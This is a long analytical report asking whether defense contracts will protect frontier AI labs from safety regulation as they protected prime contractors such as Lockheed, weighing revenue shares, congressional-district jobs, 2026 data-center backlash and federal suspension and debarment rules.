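# Whether defense work protects AI labs from regulation

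## The argument and the facts it starts from

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) buys its weapons, and more and more of its software, from private companies. In fiscal year 2022 it took on $415 billion in contract obligations, roughly half of its total budget authority, according to *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* (Chen, Park and Pasternack, 2025). For decades, contract money went mainly to a small group of prime contractors, or primes, such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. Critics of military spending say that the government protects these companies, with Congress continuing to pay for their programs and officials hesitating to punish them.

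OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025. These companies are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also face a growing body of safety rules, which are binding duties such as risk disclosure, incident reporting, outside audits and limits on release. People who make the protection argument, as this report calls it, expect defense work to shield the labs as it shielded the weapons makers, making safety rules hard to enforce.

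### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Congress and the executive branch have shielded the primes.
2. The shield came from jobs in many congressional districts, from the government's dependence on what the primes supply, and from national-security framing, the practice of presenting a regulatory question as one of national survival or rivalry.
3. Frontier labs are acquiring the same jobs, the same hold on the government and the same framing.
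4. For the labs, the shield will cover safety rules as well as budgets.

Congress's protection of Lockheed is on record, but the reasons for it are harder to establish, and they matter a great deal for the labs. If Congress acted mainly to protect jobs in members' districts, a company with a small payroll gains little political protection from a Pentagon contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to its share prospectus, as cited by the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If Congress acted mainly because the military depended on Lockheed, payroll hardly matters, and a lab could get the same protection by supplying a model that the military cannot easily replace.

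*AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the social consequences of AI, gives the fullest account of the part of the argument about framing. It holds that the idea of an AI race with China "insulates" the leading US firms "from regulatory friction" and helps to make them "too strategically important, to fail". Its evidence is a history of lobbying in which opponents of a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill all invoked the race with China. That history begins well before the labs signed their Pentagon agreements, and it does not show how many votes the argument changed. In the institute's *Big Tech enters the war business*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, more bluntly calls the firms' national-security role "simply a cover" for concentrating power and funding.

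Chen and colleagues address defense work more directly, writing that technology companies "are better able to shield themselves from oversight" as they become more entwined with national security, and that firms that make themselves essential to defense will be able to use public power for private ends. They don't name a regulator who backed off for this reason, so the claim is best read as a prediction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, as saying that leading AI companies are already influencing policy by "framing too much regulation as a national security liability".

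Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, likewise calls the race argument "a shield against regulation". Its main example of a company that lobbies this way, however, is Meta, which for years kept more distance from the Pentagon than Palantir, the data-analysis company that built much of its business on government work. If a company can use the race argument without much defense business, then defense business may not be what makes the argument effective. AI Now also records that strategic importance can bring new burdens. The US government restricted exports of advanced chips because it regards AI as a strategic asset, and the restrictions closed off markets that Nvidia and Oracle wanted.

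In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, the blogger Dubach argues that government contracts offer the labs "politically protected revenue streams" that consumer products cannot match. His argument is about income, and California could still fine a company whose income from the Pentagon was very safe.

### Four kinds of protection

That last example points to an ambiguity in the word "shielded", which can refer to four different things.

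A company may be safe from losing funding because Congress continues a program that critics want to cancel, or because the government rescues the company. In 1971, for example, the government rescued Lockheed with a loan guarantee after the L-1011 airliner had, according to Dubach, nearly destroyed the company.

A lab that does defense work may be safe from exclusion or prosecution. Agencies can bar a contractor from new federal contracts, either temporarily by suspending it or for longer by debarring it, and prosecutors can bring charges. Contractors take the possibility seriously enough to warn investors about it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, cautions in its prospectus that the government can "declare us ineligible" for new contracts.

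An AI lab may be safe from new legislation because lawmakers drop a bill or write it narrowly. It may also be safe from enforcement of existing rules because officials decline to investigate or settle for very little.

Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others, mainly because different people make the decisions and have different things to lose. A member of Congress who defends an aircraft program may be concerned about a factory at home. A Pentagon official deciding whether to debar the manufacturer has to ask who else would deliver the aircraft. A state attorney general with a complaint about a late incident report has neither concern. The type of penalty also matters, because exclusion interrupts supply and dependence is therefore a strong reason to avoid it, while a fine that the company can easily pay does not affect supply.

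A company can lose one kind of protection and keep another. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that finding in September 2026, and Anthropic continues to contest it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). This is evidence that a lab with defense work can lose federal business, but it does little to predict how Congress would vote on a bill covering every frontier lab.

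AI Now's phrase about firms too important to fail strictly refers to funding and rescue. The protection argument needs the stronger condition that labs are too strategic to regulate, meaning that officials hold back a rule or a penalty because they fear losing or weakening a supplier they need. A firm can be too important to fail and still be regulated, since governments have rescued banks and then regulated them heavily.

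### The safety rules at stake

Four laws matter most here. California's SB 53 regulates how developers of frontier models disclose their handling of catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act regulates the safety protocols and incident reports of large frontier developers. Illinois SB 315 also regulates developers of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act is much broader. It regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and separately regulates providers of general-purpose models, with further duties for providers whose models pose systemic risk. The four laws differ in their exemptions, audits and penalties.

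None of the four laws is an act of Congress, which is a problem for premise 4. The prime contractors' reputation for being protected comes from how federal bodies have treated them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do not buy the F-35 or run the Pentagon's classified networks.

Congress could close that gap through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in November 2025 President Trump urged Congress to block state regulation of AI and suggested using the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The attempt stalled, and some months earlier the Senate had rejected a similar measure by 99 votes to 1. By then the technology industry had lobbied hard against the California and New York bills, arguing in part that state rules would help Chinese competitors. By the end of 2025, the labs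 had not obtained the protection they wanted through new legislation.

### What a prime is, and how far the labs resemble one

A prime contracts directly with the government and manages the subcontractors. The word usually means the largest such companies, and there are few of them partly because the government wanted few. Dubach recounts a 1993 Pentagon dinner at which Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, told the heads of the industry that shrinking budgets could support roughly one prime for each category of equipment. Within four years, by his count, mergers had reduced 51 primes to five.

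Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, treat the dinner's outcome as part of a longer history. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly handed technology development to industry and shed its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to make innovation faster and cheaper. After the Cold War, the suppliers merged, competition dwindled, and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins see the purchase of commercial AI as the latest step in the same policy.

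By the strict definition, a lab with its own Pentagon agreement is already a prime, but it is still far from Lockheed in scale and permanence. The F-35 fighter alone brought in 27 percent of Lockheed's sales in 2025, according to Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K*, the annual filing that US law requires of listed companies. The US government says it aims to buy 2,456 of the aircraft, seven partner countries have also made commitments, and another 12 governments buy through Washington. Lockheed Martin's *2025 Annual Report* reports $75.0 billion in total sales and $193.6 billion in backlogged orders, and it describes seven-year agreements to triple production of one air-defense missile and quadruple that of another. Legislators can see such commitments years ahead and organize around them, whereas the labs' 2025 agreements pay for prototypes.

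Ownership also differs, in a way that may favor the labs. Lockheed tells investors that the government holds certain rights in technology developed under its contracts and may let competitors use it. The military mostly rents its AI, as Toh and Mullins point out, so it has limited means to inspect or control the models it relies on. Renting from a single vendor can also make it hard to switch to another.

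Palantir falls between the two groups. It owns the Maven Smart System, a command and control platform that the US military uses in many targeting operations, although public money paid for its development. The platform's tools include models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Palantir is in the position of a prime contractor and the labs supply a component. Dubach reports that the Maven contract grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and that in July 2025 the US Army combined 75 software contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion. He expects the labs to follow the same path.

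### The labs' agreements with the Pentagon

The best account of the 2025 agreements is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon may have paid less. Anthropic's was an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. In FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC, warning China is ‘moving even faster’*, the company's head of sales, Kate Jensen, says that Anthropic was using the agreement "to scope pilots".

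The agreements gave the labs a working relationship with the Pentagon as well as a sale. All four companies promised feedback on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI and briefings on current models and future trends. In return, the Pentagon could give them test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its own plans for AI. The labs also agreed to run exercises that forecast the risks of future models.

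Khlaaf objects to this last task in particular. She told the Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have focused on dangers that suit them, such as an arms race. Her objection is relevant to premise 3. No clause that the Intercept describes exempts a lab from any law, but officials who learn about AI risk mainly from the labs may come to share the labs' view of which rules are reasonable. That can happen long before the military depends on a particular model.

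In 2026 the work moved onto classified networks. The Intercept obtained a February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract under which OpenAI engineers work inside the military and may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements. In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announced agreements allow "lawful operational use" of the companies' tools.

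The number of companies on that list matters as much to the protection argument as which companies they are. Classified access brings a company closer to defense-industrial status, the standing of a supplier the military relies on. But a buyer with several suppliers can do without one of them, at least if their products are interchangeable. Some of the eight sell chips or cloud computing, which can't replace a frontier model, so there are fewer than eight real alternatives.

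### How much of their revenue comes from government

On his personal blog, Dubach puts the government's share of revenue at 92.5 percent for Lockheed, 35.8 percent for Boeing, 53.7 percent for Palantir, 5 percent for OpenAI and 2 percent for Anthropic. Company filings confirm only some of these figures.

Dubach's figure for Lockheed is plausible if it covers all governments. He writes only of "government contracts", and Lockheed lists both US agencies and allies as its principal customers, so the US government's share may be lower. His Palantir figure has the same ambiguity.

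For Boeing, Dubach uses the defense division's share of total revenue in 2024, not the government's share. A closer estimate is possible for 2025. The division had revenue of $27.2 billion, 91 percent of it from the US government, including foreign military sales made through Washington, according to the accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment and Revenue Information*. That is about $24.8 billion, or nearly 28 percent of the $89.5 billion in total revenue that Boeing (2026) reported, excluding any government work in Boeing's services division. A summary of the company's annual filing on the investor site Medici List puts the government's full share at around 35 percent.

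Anthropic gives a lower figure than Dubach. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, the company states in its prospectus that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue.

SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* notes that OpenAI's audited accounts remain private, so nobody outside the company can verify the 5 percent figure, but it looks high. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* cites a report of $25 billion in annualized revenue at the end of February 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in one year, it would have made up 0.8 percent of that revenue. Other government business could raise the share, but 5 percent would require about $1.25 billion a year.

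| Company | Government share of revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5%, possibly including allied governments | Dubach's figure |
| Palantir | 53.7% (2025), possibly including foreign governments | Dubach's figure |
| Boeing | At least 28%, probably about 35% (2025) | Company accounts; the higher figure from Medici List |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | 20.9% (2025), US government only | Prospectus, through 24/7 Wall St. |
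| OpenAI | 5%, unverified and probably too high | Dubach's figure |
| Anthropic | Under 1% | Prospectus, through Mint |

SpaceX is the only frontier lab owner that depends on government much as Boeing does. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at roughly $18.7 billion, including the past results of xAI and the social network X, and the federal share at one-fifth. That share is about $3.9 billion, nearly twenty times the ceiling of xAI's 2025 agreement, so AI can account for only a small part of it unless xAI has other, much larger federal contracts. Any protection SpaceX enjoys may come more from its rockets and satellites than from xAI's models.

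These shares measure how much a company needs the government, but the protection argument depends mostly on how much the government needs the company. Price is a poor guide to that, because an agency can build its daily work around a product that earns the supplier almost nothing. Anthropic offered its models to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and FedScoop reports similar offers from OpenAI and Google.

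Revenue affects how hard a lab will fight to keep its defense work. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing the Pentagon therefore costs it little directly, but the indirect cost could be larger. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government's view of the company may also influence commercial customers and partners.

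Dubach expects the labs to grow more dependent on defense money. He cites a Pentagon budget request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, against $1.8 billion for AI the year before. The two figures may not be comparable, because autonomous systems include drones and other hardware that the labs do not make. The labs' commercial sales have also grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, by Zvi's reading of the prospectus and press reports. A contract paying $200 million in a year would equal more than 4 percent of the 2025 revenue but only about 0.6 percent of the later figure. SpaceX's federal share of revenue fell from 25.2 percent in 2023 to 20.9 percent in 2025. Measured by revenue, both companies have become less like Lockheed, even as the Pentagon has brought AI into more of its work.

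## Jobs in congressional districts as a source of protection

The most familiar explanation for why Congress protects weapons programs is that they employ voters. Critics of military spending use the term "political engineering" for spreading a program's contracts over many districts so that legislators have a local reason to defend it. Whether AI labs could benefit in the same way depends on how many people they employ and where.

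### How political engineering works

Contractors start spreading work across congressional districts early in a program. Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014), a study of the domestic politics of military spending, notes that a prime contractor has wide discretion in choosing suppliers of parts and services after it wins a contract. The introduction to Spinney's *Defense Power Games* describes a companion tactic called front loading, in which a contractor understates a weapon's full cost to get the program started. By the time the real cost becomes clear, companies in many districts are earning money from the program.

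Contractors have a reason to prefer many small contracts to a few large ones, because work in a district can win over its representative. Opalo, in *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States*, quotes the journalist James Fallows, who estimated that a $10 million parts contract wins over one representative, splitting the money between two districts wins over two, and three contracts of $3 million each are better still.

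The suppliers' employees and their unions then have a reason to lobby. A legislator can respond without supporting the weapon or military spending. Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, gives the example of Robert Leggett, a California Democrat on the Armed Services Committee who was eager to cut the military budget but lobbied hard for a naval shipyard and an air base. Leggett said he was not about to end a submarine contract that employed 8,000 people in his district.

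Canceling a program is difficult by this stage because particular towns would bear the losses, while each taxpayer would gain very little. Thorpe writes that Congress eliminated no weapons production lines after the Soviet Union fell, even though presidents, defense secretaries and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had said the country no longer needed many of the programs.

It is harder to establish whether contractors spread the work for political reasons. Thorpe says researchers have speculated about it. Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2025) found in *Subcontracting in Federal Spending* that more than 70 percent of the money in defense subcontracts crosses state lines. In one example, Boeing received $88 million for airframe parts at its St. Louis site and passed about a quarter of it to other firms, including some in Kansas, California, Alabama, Washington and Pennsylvania. But a contractor with no interest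 in politics could distribute its work in much the same way. Prime contractors now buy many components from specialists, and for larger contracts federal rules require them to submit a plan for subcontracting to small businesses.

Park and colleagues also found that the benefit to each place is modest. Firms that win subcontracts add workers, but the increase is smaller and shorter-lived than at prime contractors. A supplier may appear on a program's map even though few of its jobs depend on the program.

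### The F-35

Lockheed Martin advertises the F-35 fighter partly as a source of jobs. On its web page *Economic Impact*, the company says the program supports more than 290,000 US jobs in 49 states and Puerto Rico, including about 22,750 union jobs.

In 2014 Lockheed's figure for the F-35 program was 125,000 jobs in 46 states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed exaggerates number of jobs on F-35 program, new report says* (2014), that total consisted of 32,500 direct jobs and 92,500 indirect ones, a category that generally covers work the program supports elsewhere in the economy. William Hartung of the Center for International Policy, a Washington nonprofit, put the likely total at 50,000 to 60,000. If Lockheed counted the direct jobs correctly, Hartung's estimate implies less than one indirect job for each direct job, compared with almost three in Lockheed's figure.

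Hartung's findings about geography, summarized by the National Taxpayers Union, which also criticizes the F-35's cost, matter more for political engineering. By Lockheed's estimates, Texas and California had more than half of the jobs, and the top five states had 70 percent. Eleven of the 46 states Lockheed counted, including Iowa, Nebraska and Louisiana, had fewer than a dozen jobs each. Hartung tested the 2014 claim, and production has grown since then, so his numbers can't settle whether 290,000 is right. They do show that a count of states reveals little about how many legislators have many jobs to protect.

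The concentration affects the two chambers of Congress differently. Those eleven states, which had almost no F-35 jobs in 2014, elect 22 senators. Texas and California elect only four senators, but at the time they had 89 House members. According to Opalo, the F-35's parts suppliers are in more than 90 congressional districts, about a fifth of the total, whereas a House majority takes 218 votes. Even a program with an unusually wide network of suppliers therefore needs votes from members who have few of its jobs in their districts and who support it for other reasons, such as party loyalty or a belief that the military needs the aircraft.

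The jobs can still help persuade members who would otherwise vote no. In 2021 some Democrats wanted to spend the F-35's budget on domestic programs, and Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had called the program a "rat hole". Breaking Defense's *Machinists Union Presses F-35 Jobs Campaign On Capitol Hill* describes how the machinists' union responded by lobbying House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Democratic leaders, warning that a party facing midterm elections should not upset union workers in states such as Texas and Georgia. The union also helped gather signatures for a letter of support from the bipartisan House F-35 Caucus. Progressive Democrats were more likely to listen to a union than to Lockheed.

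The union's aims were fairly modest. Its representatives did not expect Congress to pay for more than the 85 aircraft that the Pentagon had requested for 2022, and they concentrated on preserving the planned total of 2,456. That total still stands, and political engineering and the military's own demand for the aircraft may both have helped to preserve it. But the campaign was about money and production, and it is less clear that machinists in Fort Worth would have campaigned to spare Lockheed from an investigation or a penalty.

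### Whether defense jobs change votes

Political scientists have found a weaker link between defense jobs and congressional votes than the F-35 campaign might suggest. Thorpe told UW Today, the University of Washington's news site, that hundreds of case studies show members of Congress fighting for weapons built in their states and districts. But most statistical research finds that local economic benefits do not systematically influence members' support for military spending.

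Both findings can be correct, because defending a local project is different from supporting the Pentagon in general. Ray made this distinction with Leggett's submarine workers in mind. A representative with 8,000 constituents working on one contract will almost certainly vote to continue it, but may still vote to cut the rest of the defense budget. Earlier research that Ray reviewed found that senators from states with large defense sectors were slightly more likely to be hawks, but studies of the House found little evidence of such a link.

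Thorpe suspected that earlier researchers had missed the effect by treating defense money as equally important everywhere. A missile plant matters more to a representative whose district has few other employers than to one from a large city. The earlier researchers had also lacked good data on private manufacturers and subcontractors. Thorpe mapped the leading contractors' facilities, traced subcontracts to the places that received them, and examined how heavily each local economy relied on the industry.

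Thorpe's sample has 1,305 observations, one for each House district in each of three Congresses, with each member's support for defense spending scored from 0 to 1. One of her main variables combines the number of defense facilities in a district with low population density. She found that the most consistent supporters of military spending came disproportionately from districts that relied heavily on defense money. The parties still differed greatly, with Republicans averaging 0.88 and Democrats 0.41.

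In *Explanations of Military Spending*, Seiglie and Xiang (2022) used roll-call votes to estimate how strongly each member of the 112th House, elected in 2010, supported defense spending, and then tested what predicted that support. Republicans were more supportive, as were members whose districts had more veterans or lower unemployment. Contributions from interest groups also raised support. According to the War Prevention Initiative's summary of the study, having a military installation or an arms manufacturer in the district did not appear to influence support.

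The jobs explanation does not easily account for the unemployment result, since one would expect districts with high unemployment to value defense contracts most. But the causation could run the other way, with the contracts keeping local unemployment low.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Seiglie and Xiang recorded whether a district had a base or a manufacturer, whereas Thorpe measured how much the local economy depended on the industry. The effects of party and jobs are also hard to separate. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, points out that a disproportionate share of contracts has gone to sparsely populated areas and to the South and West, which have leaned Republican since the 1980s. Congressional Democrats supported military spending more than Republicans did in the 1950s, but the parties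 had switched positions by the 1980s, and Thorpe connects the switch to where the defense money went. An apparent effect of party in a statistical model of votes may therefore be an older effect of jobs.

All of this research concerns defense budgets and related policy. None of these scholars tested whether a member with a Lockheed plant nearby is more likely to oppose an investigation of Lockheed or a new reporting requirement. A member who would fight to save a program's jobs might not object to a fine on the company. Even a strong effect on budget votes would therefore do little to support the protection argument's fourth premise, which is about safety rules.

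### Where the labs' jobs are

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, fewer than the number of submarine workers in Leggett's district. Even if all of Anthropic's employees lived in one congressional district, they would make up less than 1 percent of its roughly 760,000 residents. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google has its headquarters in nearby Mountain View. The Bay Area has a large and varied economy, whereas Thorpe found that defense work mattered most in places with small, undiversified economies.

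Training a model is harder to divide among districts than building an aircraft. Lockheed can buy landing gear from one company and electronics from another, but a lab's own staff does most of the work on a model. The lab's main outside needs are chips, electricity and computing capacity. The data centers that provide the computing are the closest thing the labs have to a network of local suppliers.

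Data centers are in places where the labs have few employees. Texas has more than 400 (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*), and Ohio has more than 200 (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). If each employed as many people as an aircraft factory, the labs' position in Congress could become similar to Lockheed's.

A large data center, however, needs many electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers while it is being built, but far fewer people to run it. An aircraft production line, by contrast, can employ people in the same town for decades if the government keeps ordering aircraft. Construction workers have more reason to defend the next building permit than the company whose models will run in the building. That company may not own the building. In Ashville, Ohio, for example, the village's agreement was with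 a developer, EdgeConneX.

In a region where one project follows another, the building trades could have steady work for years, and their unions could lobby for data centers much as the machinists lobbied for the F-35. But they would be defending construction, which a law on incident reporting hardly affects. A limit on releasing new models might affect construction more, if it reduced the demand for computing.

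Tax revenue could give a town another reason to want a data center. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in polling earlier in the year, more people thought data centers would help local tax revenue than hurt it. But states have also given up tax revenue to attract them. In Texas, the projected cost of the sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching $3.3 billion, according to Good Jobs First research cited in Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race in November, campaigned to end the exemption. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to data centers while officials closed schools for lack of money.

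### Opposition to data centers in 2026

Texas governor Greg Abbott was at first enthusiastic about AI, saying in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, after public opinion had turned, he announced a pause on approvals. Accounts of its scope differ. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the state was to stop issuing new permits for data centers, while Slade and colleagues describe a pause on new connections to the power grid during an energy audit. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system.

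Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed his move as a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction, and beat him in November. Many things contributed to that result, but Abbott's reversal shows he judged that he would gain more by stopping new data centers than by defending them, even though his state had hundreds. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships in Ohio and Georgia, which also have many data centers.

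The local votes were even more one-sided. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 measures in ten states on November 3, and supporters of restrictions won 46. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters voted to overturn the rezoning of some 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where 430 people voted on a rule about reviewing large industrial projects. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an opposition group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

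In the NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a new data center in their community, and 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS also found 76 percent opposed, including 62 percent of Republicans and majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas. A later Rasmussen Reports survey, *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, found a smaller majority.

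The 76 percent is easier to interpret than the 56 percent. Far more voters in the NBC poll, about 90 percent, named government corruption and the cost of living as crucial or major factors. Lundry also describes an experiment that the polling firm TrueDot.ai ran in a survey OpenAI paid for. The firm asked half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and 33 percent said yes. Of the whole sample, 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue. Lundry concludes that voters cared mainly about affordability and that data centers were a part of the problem they could see and vote against.

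An issue can still affect how legislators behave without deciding elections. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 58 percent of adults said they disliked politicians who supported building data centers near their homes. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisements called Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers", and Brown won the seat. Lundry reports that a memo from the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns had described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium on data centers, though they write for an advocacy outlet that favors restrictions.

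### Whether data centers can do what subcontracts did

On this evidence, data centers cannot at present protect the labs the way subcontracts protected the primes, and in many districts they have the opposite effect. Political engineering works when people who are indifferent to a program, or even oppose it, come to support the part near them. Leggett, for example, wanted a smaller military budget but supported the submarine work in his district. Stockton University's polling in New Jersey, which Lundry also cites, found the reverse pattern for data centers. Voters split evenly, 40 percent to 40 percent, on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Building a data center in another district may therefore create another opponent.

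The difference makes sense given who pays. Taxpayers across the country fund an F-35 subcontract, so the town that gets the work pays only a tiny share of the cost. A data center serves customers everywhere, but its neighbors worry that they will pay for it through their electricity bills. In TrueDot's survey, higher bills were the most common concern about data centers, and University of Houston polling found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bills.

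One reason for caution is that many of the ballot measures concerned future construction. Machinists who lobby for the F-35 already have jobs to lose, while a town voting on a proposed data center has only been promised them. Opinion could change in places that come to depend on the facilities. The closest result of the night is weak evidence of this. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, where a developer planned a data center at an old power plant, residents adopted zoning with just 53 percent of 627 votes. Lundry's simpler explanation is that voters were less enthusiastic about general procedures than about stopping a data center they could picture.

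SpaceX has the best chance of any lab owner of building a constituency like Lockheed's. It has rocket and satellite operations in Texas, and Slade and colleagues report that Elon Musk has announced a huge chip factory in the state's Grimes County. Such factories could provide lasting jobs outside the big technology centers. The company's AI facilities have been less welcome. Mother Jones traces much of the national movement against data centers to Memphis, where Black-led community groups challenged the pollution from xAI's site and the lack of public oversight. xAI's work for the Pentagon has not ended those objections.

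Weak protection from local jobs does not by itself create support for safety rules. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centers in their community. But in TrueDot's survey, only 15 percent said AI harms were their main worry about data centers, while 23 percent said electricity bills. A legislator could satisfy many voters who worry about data centers by making the centers pay for their own power, without requiring AI labs to report incidents.

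## Government dependence as a reason not to punish a supplier

A lab with few workers in any district may still be hard to punish if the military can't do without its model. Even without sympathetic voters to protect the lab, an official who wants to exclude it may be deterred by what the government would lose while it looked for a replacement.

A company that escapes punishment because the government depends on it is too strategic to regulate. Commentators often say "too big to fail" even when they don't mean a rescue from insolvency. In 2024, after Boeing agreed to plead guilty to a crime, the aviation consultant Andrew Charlton told Airforce Technology that the company was very close to being "too big to fail" in defense. He meant that the Pentagon would find a way to keep buying from Boeing despite a conviction, which it might do even if the company's finances were excellent.

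Dependence on a supplier also differs from regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the firms it regulates, perhaps because its staff share the industry's outlook or hope to work there later. Officials who depend on a supplier may leave it alone even if they dislike it intensely. Replacing the officials might end capture, but the new ones would still depend on the same supplier. A second supplier would end that dependence but would not change officials who favor the whole industry.

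### The cost of excluding a supplier

Exclusion is a credible threat only if the government would gain more from it than it would lose:

B > V × T

Here B is the benefit of excluding the company, V is the value to the government of one month's supply, and T is the number of months needed to replace the company. V × T is the value the government loses during the disruption. V can be far higher than the price, as with the models that labs offered to federal agencies for $1 a year.

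Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency gets $60 million of value a month from a product, and that excluding a dishonest supplier would save it $200 million in future fraud and faulty work. In the first case, the supplier is the only company that makes the product, and a newcomer would need 30 months to match it. In the second, three companies share the work equally, and the other two could replace the dishonest one in three months.

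| Invented example | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly value of the company's supply (V) | $60 million | $20 million |
| Months to replace it (T) | 30 | 3 |
| Cost of disruption (V × T) | $1.8 billion | $60 million |
| Benefit of exclusion (B) | $200 million | $200 million |
| Is exclusion credible? | No | Yes |

Most of the difference comes from the replacement time. If the agency bought everything from one of the three companies, and the others could still take over in three months, excluding that company would cost $180 million in disruption and the threat to do so would remain credible. If the agency split the work among three companies that could not do each other's jobs, and each took 30 months to replace, excluding any one of them would cost $600 million. An agency therefore keeps its power over a supplier by having a substitute ready, whether or not it buys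 from that substitute now.

If a company knows that an agency would lose by excluding it, the threat of exclusion gives the company little reason to avoid misconduct.

A fine barely disrupts supply, so the government can credibly threaten to fine even its only supplier. But that supplier may try to recover the money by raising prices, and a fine large enough to cripple the company would interrupt supply.

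The inequality also assumes that one official weighs all the harms and benefits of a penalty, but these may fall on different people. Airline passengers would benefit from a penalty that made Boeing more careful, while the Air Force would have to deal with any late aircraft.

### How suspension and debarment work

The rules for excluding contractors are in *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing. An agency can suspend a company when there is adequate evidence that the company committed fraud or another serious offense, or when prosecutors indict it. Debarment usually follows a conviction, a civil judgment or an agency's own finding of misconduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, a suspension generally lasts as long as the investigation or court case, and a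 debarment generally lasts no more than three years. Both normally apply across the executive branch.

Agencies may exclude a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company. The official in charge therefore looks at the company's "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust it with a contract now. A company that has committed a serious offense can argue that it has dismissed the people involved, repaid the money and tightened its controls. It must prove this, but the official may accept the argument and take no action, even when there are clear grounds for debarment.

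The regulation directs officials to consider the risk of doing business with a dishonest company in the future, and every reform the company makes reduces that risk. The benefit of excluding the company is therefore smaller than the public might expect, since many people would also count retribution and the warning to other companies.

Officials can also settle for an administrative agreement. The company typically admits wrongdoing and accepts measures such as outside audits, staff training and access to its records. It remains eligible for contracts, but the agency can still debar it for breaking the agreement.

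Two other provisions limit disruption. A suspended or debarred company can usually finish its current contracts, although an agency generally may not extend them or add work. An agency head can also waive the exclusion by stating in writing a "compelling reason" to buy from the company. The waiver covers only that agency, so a company might keep selling missiles to the Air Force while other departments refused to buy from it.

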